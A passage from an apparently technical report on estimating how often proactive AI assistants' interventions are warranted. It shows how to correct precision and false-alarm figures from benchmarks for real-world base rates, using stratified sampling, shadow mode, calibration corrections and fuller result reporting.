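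Clips in other benchmarks are short too. *ProactEgoMem* lists average lengths for several other benchmarks of proactive video assistants, ranging from about two minutes for ProactiveVideoQA, the source of Yang and colleagues' 200 videos, to about 38 minutes for Pro²Bench. To measure H for everyday use, a developer needs recordings of many ordinary hours that nobody selected for their events. A single hour without a false alarm shows only that H is probably not very high.

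## Measuring how often an intervention is warranted

Five needs a day is an assumption in the running example. To correct a real assistant's score, a developer has to measure that number. With ten needs a day, A's precision would be 0.16 instead of 0.09.

### What counts as a need

The 25.3% base rate in Tang and colleagues' log comes from counting uses of an AI tool, more than half of which were information lookups or general knowledge questions. Few people would open a chatbot for any of the five needs in the running example, such as a forgotten dose of medicine or a suspicious card payment. A count of chatbot uses could therefore be far higher than five a day and still include none of these needs.

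One can also estimate how often an intervention is warranted by counting the offers people accept. But, as in ProactiveBench, this count rises with the number and quality of the assistant's offers. People also accept help they would never have missed if it hadn't been offered, such as the reminder to stand up in *ProAgent*.

An annotator's verdict doesn't depend on the assistant, as long as the annotator can't see what the assistant did. This makes it the best of the three for correcting a precision score. However, the developer must define a need the same way when measuring b, R and F.

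Annotators also have to decide how long a need lasts. The participants in *ProAgent* reviewed their own recordings and marked the time window in which each piece of help would have been acceptable. The windows averaged 2.8 minutes, so an assistant that decides once a minute would judge about three moments in each. If the five needs in the running example lasted that long, they would cover 14 of the day's 960 moments, and the base rate would be 1.5% instead of 0.5%. But one good alert would meet each need, so the remaining minutes in its window would not warrant another. Counting needs per hour avoids counting the same need more than once.

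### Labelling random moments

The simplest method is to record ordinary days, draw moments at random and ask people to label them. This is unbiased but very inefficient when needs are rare. In the running example, 300 random moments contain on average 1.6 that warrant an intervention. About one such sample in five would contain none. Another one in five would contain three or more, giving an estimated base rate of 1% or higher, which is at least about double the true figure. Even a sample with no needs would be compatible with a base rate of up to about 1%, or nearly ten needs a day.

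To estimate a small base rate b to within ±h with 95% confidence, a developer needs to label about 1.96² × b / h² random moments. In the running example, estimating b to within a fifth of its true value would take about 18,400 labels, or more than 19 full days.

### Sampling more where needs are likely

Pinterest has a similar problem when it estimates what share of views goes to posts that break its rules, because such posts are rare and human labelling is expensive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a risk model to score posts and samples high-scoring posts more often. Every post keeps some chance of selection, even if the model gave it a low score or none. The system weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a post with a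 chance of 1 in 50 counts as 50 posts. The system never uses the risk score as a label, so a poor risk model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

A developer can do the same with a day's moments by dividing them into groups, or strata, and labelling a different share of each. Suppose C runs for 20 days, which contain 19,200 moments and 100 needs. It catches 90 of the needs. Eight of the ten it misses follow an event on the phone, and the other two arise when nothing has happened.

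| Stratum | Moments | Needs | Share labelled | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C would act | 367 | 90 | All | 367 |
| C silent, recent event on the phone | 568 | 8 | 1 in 4 | 142 |
| C silent, no recent event | 18,265 | 2 | 1 in 50 | 365 |

By labeling these 874 moments, the developer would find about 92 of the 100 needs. After weighting, the estimate would average 100, with a standard error of about 11. If the developer instead labeled 874 moments chosen at random, they would find only four or five needs, and the standard error would be about 46.

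The software has to assign moments to strata before anyone labels them, so it can't use a category that requires human judgement, such as "near miss". It can use events it detects automatically, such as a call, a message or a calendar change in the last minute. The developer should also mix the strata before labelling, so that annotators can't tell which moments produced an alert.

Most of the remaining error comes from the two needs in quiet time. The sample usually misses both, and the estimate is around 98. About one time in 25, it includes one, and the estimate jumps to around 148. Dobi and colleagues flag estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted positives, and experts recheck those cases when a sudden change triggers an alert. Leaving out quiet time would make the estimate steadier, but it would assume that C misses nothing there.

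### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, an assistant runs on real data and records its decisions without showing them to the user. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), of Google Labs, propose this for programming assistants in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*. The software would log events during normal work and store the assistant's decisions, including decisions to show nothing. Benchmark developers would then sample decision points from quiet intervals as well as from candidate alerts, the moments when the assistant might have shown something. The paper reports no measurements.

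Annotators would see only the evidence available before each sampled moment. In one of the paper's examples, a payment company announces that it will retire an old version of its software interface in two weeks. The assistant should stay silent at first, because the programmer is busy with an unrelated problem and no tests are failing. It should speak later, when the programmer starts changing the checkout code, warnings appear in the tests and colleagues confirm that they will switch this week. An annotator who knew about these later events might wrongly label the first moment as a missed opportunity.

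Hindsight can also lead annotators to miss a warranted intervention. Suppose the school calls the clinic patient at 14:10 and the call turns out to be about a lost jumper. An annotator who knew this might say the phone should have stayed silent, but nobody could have known the reason for the call when it arrived.

Bui and Evangelopoulos also warn against two shortcuts. Counting every task the user completed as a missed opportunity to help would inflate the base rate, because people do many things each day without needing help. Treating every dismissed alert as wrong would lower it, because users sometimes dismiss useful alerts when they are busy.

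Shadow mode can overstate how long needs last. If an assistant pointed out a double booking at 9:00, the need would end then. In shadow mode the user hears nothing and might not notice the clash until 10:30, so a minute-by-minute count would include 90 warranted moments instead of one. This is another reason to count needs rather than minutes.

### Working back from the alarm rate

Shadow mode gives a developer the assistant's alarm rate, the share of all moments at which it would act, without any labelling. The alarm rate includes correct interventions and false alarms:

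alarm rate = bR + (1 − b)F

Solving for b gives

b = (alarm rate − F) / (R − F)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Assistant A acts at 5.44% of moments, so the formula gives (0.0544 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 0.5%, which is correct. But the result is extremely sensitive to F:

| F used in the formula | Estimated b | Needs a day |
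|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 1.10% | 10.6 |
| 0.050 | 0.52% | 5.0 |
| 0.055 | −0.07% | Below zero |

Almost all of A's alarms are false, so the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and a small error in F can double the estimate or make it negative. An error in recall matters much less, since using 0.80 instead of 0.90 would raise the estimate only from 5.0 to 5.7 needs a day.

Medical studies have the same difficulty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. A separate study had given the rapid test to 32 pregnant people without HIV and found one false positive. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The paper's figures imply that the estimate would have been 5.7% if the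 separate study had found no false positives, and about −1% if it had found two.

A larger validation study doesn't always solve the problem. In a survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, 1.5% of people tested positive. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) gives the test's false positive rate as 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 1.7%. The top of that range is above 1.5%, so false positives alone could explain the result.

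The variance formula from Edwards and colleagues gives the number of labels A would need. To estimate b to within a fifth, a developer would have to measure F on about 230,000 no-action moments, even if R and the alarm rate were known exactly. Labelling random moments and counting those that need an intervention would take only 18,400 labels. Calculating b from F, R and the alarm rate saves labels only if F is roughly lower than b, and in that case about half or more of the assistant's alerts are already correct.

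The formula works with a value of F from a benchmark or another group of users only if the error rates are the same in the new setting. C acts at 30% of near misses and at 1.9% of all moments in a day. Using the near-miss rate as F would give a base rate of −47%. A negative base rate is obviously wrong, but a smaller error in F could give a wrong answer that looks plausible.

The alarm rate is more useful for setting an upper limit on b. Correct interventions can't outnumber all interventions, so b can't exceed the alarm rate divided by R. For B, the cautious assistant, this means b is at most 1.35%, or 13 needs a day, without any estimate of F. The limit depends on B having the same recall in daily use as in the test.

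Developers can also combine alarm rates with direct labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen formula with PPI++. Here, PPI++ would start with the base rate in a labelled random sample and adjust it for any difference between the assistant's alarm rate in that sample and its alarm rate in the full record. PPI++ is more stable than the Rogan-Gladen formula when the detector is poor, but even with an unlimited unlabelled record, it would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 7% for A and 22% for C.

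### Using a language model as the annotator

Pinterest labels its samples with a language model, which cut labelling costs by more than a factor of ten. But a labeller's false positives cause the same problem as an assistant's. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to posts that break a rule, a labeller with a 0.1% false positive rate will produce about as many false detections as real ones. In the running example, a model that caught 90% of needs but wrongly flagged 1% of the other moments would count 14 needs a day instead of five.

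The Rogan-Gladen formula can also correct for this. Dobi and colleagues apply it once the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For the 960-moment day, that threshold would be a false positive rate of about 0.05%. They estimate the labeller's error rates on a subsample from the same sampling design, because test cases chosen for convenience could have a different mix of easy and hard cases.

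Fiedler shows how much these error rates can vary. He used language models to judge whether two other models had answered exam questions correctly, and measured each judge by its recall minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look clearly worse. A developer who checks a labeller on students' phone logs and then uses it on nurses' logs could make a similar mistake. Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest having language models propose labels and people check them.

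### Differences between users and times of day

A base rate of five needs a day could be an average across users who have two and users who have eight. A's precision would be about 4% for the first group and 13% for the second. Some participants in *ProAgent* valued price comparisons for expensive products, while others found them promotional or preferred to check prices themselves. The 20 participants recorded only 4.6 hours each on average. Recording the same people for longer would improve the estimate for them, but would add little information about how other users differ.

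The base rate can also vary with the time of day. If four of the five needs arose during four busy hours around the commute, the base rate would be 1.7% in those hours and 0.14% in the other twelve. Sampling only the busy hours would overstate the day's base rate by a factor of about three. The recordings therefore have to cover all the hours in which the assistant will run, or the developer has to weight them to match.

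Needs can also come in bursts. Tang and colleagues measured this from the gaps between uses of AI tools, with a score that is 0 for random events and approaches 1 for tightly clustered ones. Their users scored 0.787, so the standard deviation of the gaps was about eight times their average length. Some of this may reflect nights and breaks between work sessions. A few consecutive hours might include a whole burst or miss every one, so a developer should spread the sample over many days. The error estimate should also treat each user or day as a unit, because treating every minute as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

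### What privacy filters remove

Logs of real use are rarely complete. Tang and colleagues used software that filtered out sensitive applications, such as banking and medical apps, as it recorded. Participants could then delete any screenshot without giving a reason. The researchers acknowledge that these protections may bias the data towards less sensitive activities.

In the running example, such a filter could remove the suspicious payment and the forgotten medicine. The log would then show three needs a day instead of five, and the two missing needs may be the ones that matter most to the user. Suppose the filter removed 40 minutes in total, and the developer knew only that figure. The day's base rate could be anywhere from 0.3%, if none of those minutes warranted an intervention, to 4.5%, if all of them did. A better solution is to let users label the sensitive moments on their own devices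 and send the developer only the totals.

### Why simulated days can't supply the rate

A simulation avoids the privacy problem, but its designer decides how often needs arise. Counting the needs in PARE-Bench or HALO-Arena would therefore only recover a number their designers chose.

A simulated day can have a realistic base rate only if its event frequencies come from measurements of real use. The designer needs to know how many calls, messages and calendar changes real users receive in an hour, and what share of each kind warrants an intervention. Realistic timing alone isn't enough. Tang and colleagues gave a language model the candidate moments from real users' records and had it decide at each one whether to turn to an AI tool. The model's decisions had a burstiness score of 0.166, against 0.787 for the real users, so it didn't reproduce when people sought help.

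## Recomputing precision for real use

A developer who knows how often interventions are warranted can recompute a test's precision for ordinary use in five steps:

1. Divide the no-action moments into strata that software can recognise, such as minutes with a recent call, message or calendar change and minutes without one.
2. Measure recall on warranted moments, and a separate false positive rate in each no-action stratum.
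3. Count how often each stratum occurs in ordinary use.
4. Multiply each rate by the number of moments it applies to. This gives the correct interventions and false alarms per day, and from them precision and false alarms per hour.
5. Repeat step 4 over the range of rates and frequencies that the data allow.

### The weighted formula

Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of no-action moments that fall in each stratum during ordinary use, and F₁, F₂ and so on the false positive rates there. Then

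precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)(w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …))

The weights add up to 1. With only one stratum, w₁ is 1 and the expression becomes the simple formula.

For assistant C, the day's 40 near misses have a weight of 0.042 and its 915 quiet moments a weight of 0.958. The weighted average of its false positive rates, 30% on near misses and 0.2% on quiet moments, is 1.4%. This gives a precision of 0.25, the same as the direct count.

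A developer can get the same result by weighting each test case. Brabec and Machlica do this for two classes. They multiply the number of correct interventions by the real base rate divided by the test's base rate, and the number of false alarms by the real share of no-action cases divided by their share in the test. If the no-action cases are divided into strata, each stratum gets its own weight.

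Discarding cases until the test has the right base rate wastes data. Brabec and colleagues used an image classifier to find agamas, a kind of lizard, in a collection where one image in 1,000 shows one. They wanted to know how it would perform if one image in 100 did. Applying the formula to the whole collection gave one precision-recall curve. When they instead discarded images without agamas at random until about 5,000 remained, and repeated this 30 times, the curve was noticeably different each time.

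### Assistant C with limited data

The developer of C doesn't know its true error rates. Suppose the developer adds 300 quiet moments, drawn at random from ordinary recordings, to the earlier test of 50 warranted moments and 50 near misses, and C acts at none of the 300.

| Kind of moment | Snapshots | C acted | Moments in a day | Moments each snapshot stands for | Interventions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
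| Warranted | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Near miss | 50 | 15 | 40 | 0.8 | 12 |
| Quiet | 300 | 0 | 915 | 3.05 | 0 |

The estimated precision is 4.5 / 16.5, or 0.27. This is slightly too high, because C does sometimes act in quiet time. With a false positive rate of 0.2%, it had a 55% chance of getting through 300 quiet moments without a false alarm.

A test with no false alarms still sets an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of no false alarms in n independent moments is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 moments, that chance is about 5%. It would be even lower at a higher rate, so a developer who sees no false alarms in 300 moments can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%.

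The general version is the rule of three: if no events occur in n trials, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is below 1% after 299 trials with no events and below 0.1% after 2,995. The 3 changes with the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service that estimates how many records match a description, accepts 90% confidence for rare matches and so uses 2.3/n.

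At a rate of 1%, C would raise about nine false alarms a day in quiet time, and its precision would be 4.5 / 25.65, or 0.18. The test results are therefore consistent with a precision of either 0.27 or 0.18, even though C made no mistakes at the quiet moments tested.

### Why quiet time dominates the uncertainty

The day has 23 times as many quiet moments as near misses, so an error of one percentage point in the estimated false-alarm rate changes the forecast by nine false alarms a day for quiet moments, but by only 0.4 for near misses. If the test had included 50 quiet moments instead of 300, again with no false alarms, the upper limit on their false-alarm rate would be 5.8%, or 53 false alarms a day, and precision could be as low as 0.06.

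With 300 quiet moments, precision also depends on the other inputs. The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their estimated values. The range for needs comes from the 20-day sample described earlier, which had a standard error of about 11 needs.

| Input | Data | Plausible range | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, quiet moments | 0 of 300 | 0 to 1% | 0.27 to 0.18 |
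| False positive rate, near misses | 15 of 50 | 19% to 44% | 0.37 to 0.20 |
| Needs a day | About 100 in 20 days | 3.9 to 6.1 | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| Recall | 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | 0.25 to 0.29 |

Quiet time still produces the lowest figure, but the near misses now contribute about as much uncertainty. Precision is 0.10 with all four inputs at their worst values and 0.43 with all four at their best. That range is too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together. A better method is to draw each input at random from its range of uncertainty, compute precision, repeat several thousand times and report the middle 95% of the results.

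Adding more quiet moments to the test takes little extra annotation. To estimate the false positive rate in quiet time, annotators need to check only the moments when C acts, because the few needs it misses hardly change the number of moments without a need. In 3,000 quiet moments, C would act about six times.

Brabec and colleagues prove that if recall and the false positive rate are each known to within some relative error, the precision calculated with the simple formula for any base rate is wrong by no more than the larger of the two errors. In their example, a margin of only 0.0005 on a false positive rate of 0.001 is a relative error of 50%, so the theorem limits the error in precision to 0.5. The exact maximum error in that example is about 0.31. The theorem doesn't cover a test with no false alarms, because the relative error then has no finite value, so the developer needs the rule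 of three in that case.

### How many clean hours are enough

*Proactive Service Agents* defines false alarms per hour using only hours under complete observation, which excludes hours when a privacy filter switched off the recording. If an assistant raises false alarms at random at an average rate of H per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−HT), which falls to 5% when HT is about 3. T hours without a false alarm therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/T. Showing a rate below one per eight hours takes about 24 observed hours without a false alarm.

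Demonstrating higher precision requires longer recordings. If a user has five needs a day and the assistant's recall is 0.90, the assistant reaches a precision of 0.9 only if it raises no more than one false alarm every 32 hours. To show this, a developer needs 96 hours of recordings without a false alarm, or six 16-hour days.

A test with one false alarm is still usable, but the limit rises from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the recording has to last 38 hours instead of 24 to support the same limit. The developer must choose the length of the recording in advance. An assistant that raises one false alarm every eight hours has a 5% chance of passing a 24-hour test, but if the developer repeats the test 20 times and reports the best result, the chance rises to 64%.

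### Users and days as the unit

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent, but an assistant that misreads a user's habits may repeat the mistake every day. In that case, 24 hours of data from one user give a much less reliable estimate of the error rate than one hour from each of 24 users.

Suppose the 300 quiet moments come from ten users, 30 from each, and errors within a user have a correlation of 0.1. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of moments per user and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 moments are equivalent to about 77 independent ones. The upper limit on the false positive rate rises from 1% to nearly 4%, and the lowest plausible precision falls from 0.18 to about 0.09.

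When a test includes some false alarms, the developer can estimate the uncertainty in precision with a resampling method called the bootstrap. The software draws users at random with replacement until it has as many as the original sample, keeps all the data from each one, and recomputes precision. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much precision depends on which users took part. If all the data come from one user, the software can resample days instead, but the result applies only to that user.

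Resampling fails when there are no false alarms, because every new sample also has none. The rule of three then has to use the number of users, not the number of moments, as its sample size. If none of 20 users had a false alarm, up to about 14% of similar users might have one in a recording of the same length.

### Correcting probabilities and thresholds

Many assistants estimate the probability that an intervention is warranted and act when it exceeds a threshold. Those probabilities are calibrated if an intervention is warranted at 90% of the moments that receive a probability of 0.90. Calibration on a test doesn't carry over to a setting with a different base rate.

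Under label shift, the condition that the simple formula relies on, the correction is straightforward. As Tasche shows, dividing the odds for a particular moment by the base-rate odds leaves a ratio that depends only on how typical the evidence is of each class. That ratio is the same in both settings, so

odds in use = odds on the test × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds on the test)

A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1 on a balanced test but 1 to 191 over the day, so the corrected odds are 9 to 191, a probability of about 0.045. A developer who wants the assistant to act only when an intervention is more likely than not to be warranted has to set the threshold at 0.995 instead of 0.5 on the assistant's original probability scale.

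This correction can overshoot for the same reason as the simple formula. If the test's no-action cases were all near misses, a probability of 0.90 means only that the moment looks nine times more typical of a need than of a near miss. The day has eight near misses for every need, so the corrected odds of a need are 9 to 8, or a probability of 0.53, provided the moment looks nothing like quiet time.

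A new threshold changes both recall and the false positive rates, so the developer has to set the threshold first and then measure recall and those rates on data that was not used to choose it.

### PRISM's rule for intervening

The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe an assistant that estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept its offer. It intervenes if

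p(accept) ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + p(need) × C(miss))

where C is the cost of each error. Intervening risks a refused offer, at an expected cost of (1 − p(accept)) × C(false alarm). Staying silent risks a miss, at an expected cost of p(accept) × p(need) × C(miss). The rule picks the cheaper option. If a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, the threshold for acceptance is 0.36 when p(need) is 0.9 and 0.83 when it is 0.1. When the first estimate is within 0.1 of the threshold, the assistant reasons at greater length before deciding, which happened in about 11% of cases.

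The rule needs calibrated probabilities. When Fu and colleagues applied it to a model they had neither trained for the task nor calibrated, the model's F1 was 70%, compared with 81% using a fixed threshold of 0.5. They accept that a large change in the data could make the thresholds unsuitable unless the assistant is recalibrated during use.

PRISM's developers tested it on the ProactiveBench events, but with their own panel of language models as judges. Without the extra reasoning, their trained model had a recall of 100%, a precision of 71.08% and an accuracy of 71.07%. These figures imply that about 71% of the judged events warranted help and that the model intervened at almost every judged event. PRISM's main published scores, including a precision of 77%, also imply that it almost never stayed silent when it should have, so it could score well on this test while rarely withholding help.

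Suppose the assistant's probabilities were calibrated on events like these, and it then ran for the 960-moment day. If both probabilities were 0.90, it would intervene. Correcting for the drop in base rate from 71% to 0.5% would reduce each to about 0.02 and raise the threshold for intervening to 0.96, so the assistant would stay silent. Without this correction, PRISM could therefore interrupt constantly while following its cost rule exactly.

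Correcting both probabilities this way can also make the assistant too cautious. The rule multiplies them as if need and acceptance were independent, so it counts the rarity of needs twice. In this example, the assistant would speak only if a miss were roughly 2,800 times as bad as a false alarm. If users accept help exactly when they need it, the correct ratio is about 52. When needs are rare, it would be safer to estimate a single probability that an intervention is warranted and act when it exceeds C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

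Fu and colleagues tested how PRISM responds to calibration errors. Moderate errors changed up to 18% of its decisions, and F1 stayed above 82%. But these tests all used the same events, so the base rate never changed.

A developer can also ask whether the assistant is worth running at all. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) considers a related case, in which software interrupts another AI agent that seems about to fail. If interruptions rescue a share r of failing runs and spoil a share d of successful ones, they help only when the agent's failure rate is above d / (r + d). The paper recommends a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to measure these rates. A pilot of that size would be far too small for the phone assistant, since 100 random moments contain on average half a need. C makes 4.5 correct interventions and 13.8 false alarms a day, so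 by similar reasoning it is worth running only if the benefit of meeting a need is more than about three times the harm of a false alarm.

### Evidence from medical imaging

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested these corrections on 30 medical image classification tasks. They developed classifiers for each task, evaluated them on balanced test sets, then varied the class mix in a separate set until the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the difference between the two sets. Thresholds tuned on the balanced set no longer worked well, and without recalibration F1 differed from its balanced-test value by as much as 0.46.

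Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, did not solve the problem. For a two-class task, it divides the log odds by a constant. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 whatever the constant, although the right value over the 960-moment day would be 0.005. Godau and colleagues also added a constant for each class and weighted the calibration cases by how common their class would be in use. This kept calibration error close to zero and reduced the loss from decisions by 25% on average, compared with no recalibration.

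Their full procedure has five steps: estimate the new class frequencies, recalibrate, choose a performance measure that uses those frequencies, set the decision rule, and validate the result on data from the new setting, which they still call indispensable. The procedure relies on label shift. The largest imbalance they tested was 10 to 1, while the phone assistant's is 191 to 1.

A later competition to find early cancer in images of the oesophagus tested systems at a more realistic ratio of 100 normal images for every cancerous one (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*). Eleven teams submitted systems, and precision at 90% recall was low for most of them. One team recalibrated its system for this ratio, citing a 2025 paper with the same first author as the 2023 study.

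The competition also shows that a base-rate correction can't fix a drop in performance caused by a change in the images. One system's area under the ROC curve averaged 0.95 in the team's own cross-validation but was 0.77 on a separate development set. The base rate doesn't affect this measure, so the development images must have been harder or different. At 90% recall, the system's precision on the development set was 0.011, about what flagging every image would achieve with 100 negatives per positive.

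Jaspers and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling individual images. If several images came from the same patient, the intervals are probably too narrow. The same would be true for an assistant tested on many minutes from each user.

### A later test on a proactive assistant

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, trained a small model to decide when a desktop assistant should make a suggestion. They calibrated its probabilities on events where 55% warranted a suggestion, then tested the model on events where about 34% did. Temperature scaling reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.34 to 0.23, which is still large, and changed no decisions at the threshold of 0.5.

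The model fired at 59% of events that mentioned no identifiable file, application or web page, and at 92% of the others. By a stricter set of labels, only 19% and 26% of these events, respectively, needed a suggestion. For the two groups combined, this works out to the model firing at about 81% of events, while 24% needed a suggestion, so its precision on those labels can't have been higher than 0.29.

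The base rate is probably only part of the explanation. In the original training data, 88% of labels were positive, but Liu and colleagues gave those cases less weight, so the two classes counted about equally. The meaning of a positive label also changed, which rescaling the odds can't correct. In training, a positive label usually meant that the data included a proposed task, but in calibration it meant that a judge had rejected silence.

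### When reweighting can't rescue a test

If a test has no quiet moments, the developer has no measured quiet-time false positive rate to weight. For C, that rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so precision could be anything from 0.27 down to 0.005. The developer can assume a rate, but the assumption then largely determines the result.

To weight the test cases, the developer must also know how they were chosen. If someone browsed a log and kept the moments that looked interesting, nobody can tell how many ordinary moments each one represents. Counting how often near misses occur in use partly solves this, but only if the chosen near misses are typical. If they were unusually hard, C's 30% error rate is too high for near misses in general. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes a similar point about reports of zero failures,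 which readers can interpret only if they know how many trials were run and how they were selected.

Reweighting also fails when the assistant's behaviour depends on what it did earlier. Pei and colleagues compared two Gemini models at 623 checkpoints where both saw the same history. Gemini3.1-Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini3.8-Flash, and the share of its responses that annotators accepted was 15 points lower. This compares single decisions fairly, but over a real day the two models would have produced very different histories. Reweighting the checkpoints can't show how those histories would affect later decisions, so the developer has to let the assistant run and respond to the consequences of its own interventions.

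## How to report the result

Assistant C has a precision of 0.75 on a test of warranted moments and near misses, and about 0.25 over an ordinary day. Both figures are correct, but a reader given only one can't work out the other without knowing how the developer chose the moments and how often C acted at each kind of moment.

### A complete report for assistant C

The table below lists what a developer should publish alongside a precision figure, with values for C. These values assume that ten users each recorded and reviewed one full day, which gave the 50 warranted moments, and that the developer tested 3,000 quiet moments. Ranges are 95% intervals.

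| Item | Assistant C |
|---|---|
| Version tested | One version, with its threshold fixed before the test |
| How moments were chosen | All warranted moments from ten reviewed days, plus random near misses and quiet moments from the same days |
| Definition of a near miss | A minute needing no action, just after a call, message or calendar change |
| Moments tested | 50 warranted, 50 near misses, 3,000 quiet |
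| Recall | 45 of 50, or 90% (79% to 96%) |
| False positive rate, near misses | 15 of 50, or 30% (19% to 44%) |
| False positive rate, quiet moments | 6 of 3,000, or 0.2% (0.07% to 0.4%) |
| Assumed base rate | 5 needs in 960 minutes, or 0.5% (3.9 to 6.1 needs a day) |
| Assumed mix of other moments | 40 near misses and 915 quiet moments a day |
| Source of both assumptions | 874 labelled moments from 20 further days in shadow mode |
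| Precision at that base rate | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) |
| False alarms | 13.8 a day (9 to 20), or 0.86 an hour |
| Polling interval | One minute |
| Matching rule | An alert is correct only in the minute of the need, and every repeat is an error |
| Meaning of "false alarm" | An alert at a moment when annotators judged silence to be right |

The intervals for precision and false alarms assume that the moments are independent. If errors within a user had a correlation of 0.1, the interval for precision would widen to roughly 0.13 to 0.41. A developer with only ten users should publish the wider interval.

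As a direct check, annotators labelled all 367 of C's alerts from the 20 days in shadow mode and judged 90 of them warranted, again a precision of 0.25. A developer with such a record should publish the measured precision too. The calculated figure is still useful because the developer can recompute it for users with different needs without collecting new alerts.

The last row matters because users don't always accept or reject an alert outright. In Nathani and colleagues' test, the simulated user accepted 72.1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals directly and rejected 7.8%. It ignored the remaining 20% or so and looked for more information, for example by opening an email after seeing only its first line. Precision is 72% if these responses count as false alarms and 90% if they are left out (arithmetic from the published rates). Nathani and colleagues interpret a high share of such responses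 as a sign that the assistant speaks too early, so it is best to report them separately.

### Plotting precision against the base rate

Many readers will have a different base rate in mind from the one in the table, so the report should also plot precision against the base rate, as Brabec and Machlica suggested. Brabec and colleagues later named this plot the positive-prevalence precision curve. Its horizontal axis is logarithmic, so 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally far apart. On a linear axis from 0 to 50%, every base rate below 1% would fall in the first fiftieth of the width.

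The curve is S-shaped. At the far left, almost every alert is false, and doubling the base rate nearly doubles precision. The curve is steepest around a precision of one half and flattens as precision approaches 1. When needs are rare, the curves of different assistants have almost the same shape, and a better assistant's curve lies further to the left. One can therefore compare assistants by the base rate at which half their alerts are right. Assistant A reaches that point at about 50 warranted moments a day, C at about 15 and B at about 8.

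A reader who doesn't know the true rate can mark the lowest and highest plausible values on the axis and read off the precision at each. That range may be enough for a decision. For example, if a product needs a precision of one half and nobody believes users have more than ten needs a day, C isn't good enough, and measuring the base rate more accurately won't change that.

The same plot can show how users differ, but only if the mix of no-action moments is the same for all of them. Someone with more needs, though, probably also gets more calls and messages that resemble needs. The next table compares C's precision if every user has 40 near misses a day with its precision if near misses rise in proportion to needs.

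| Needs a day | Base rate | Precision with 40 near misses a day | Precision with eight near misses per need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.52% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.04% | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 2.08% | 0.57 | 0.27 |

In the last column, C's precision is almost the same for a user with 20 needs as for one with five. A developer who plots only the usual curve would overstate precision for busy users. Plotting both versions, or counting near misses separately for light and heavy users, would be better.

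Each curve also applies to only one threshold, so an assistant with an adjustable threshold needs several curves. Brabec and colleagues add a band around the curve to show the uncertainty in recall and the false positive rate. They prove that the band is widest where precision is around one half, which is often where a developer is deciding whether an assistant is good enough.

### What recent papers report

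Papers on proactive assistants from 2025 and 2026 already include many of these items, but different papers include different ones.

| Paper | Items from the list that it reports |
|---|---|
| *ProAgent* | Hours recorded, number of people and average length of a need |
| Tang and colleagues | Precision, recall, how no-action moments were chosen, and the share of logged events that involved an AI tool |
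| Nathani and colleagues | Share of turns with a proposal, and how the simulated user responded |
| Zhang and colleagues | Precision, recall and the results on ten near misses |
| *ProactEgoMem* | Precision, recall, polling interval, and the number of events and hours |
| Yang and colleagues | F1, false alarms per minute, polling interval and matching rule |
| Pei and colleagues | How often each model stayed silent, and whether rejected interventions came too early or too late |

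The streaming papers in the table are better at reporting time and matching, and the snapshot papers are better at reporting how the moments were chosen. The biggest omission is the base rate and false positive rate, which readers of the snapshot benchmarks have to work out themselves. Reporting both would add two columns to a results table.

Oh and colleagues' simulation includes cases where the assistant should do nothing because a need has already been met or no longer matters. They score the quality of the work, its timing, and whether the assistant acted as independently as the user wanted. These scores are useful, but they don't show how many interruptions were warranted.

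### Silence rates and withheld messages

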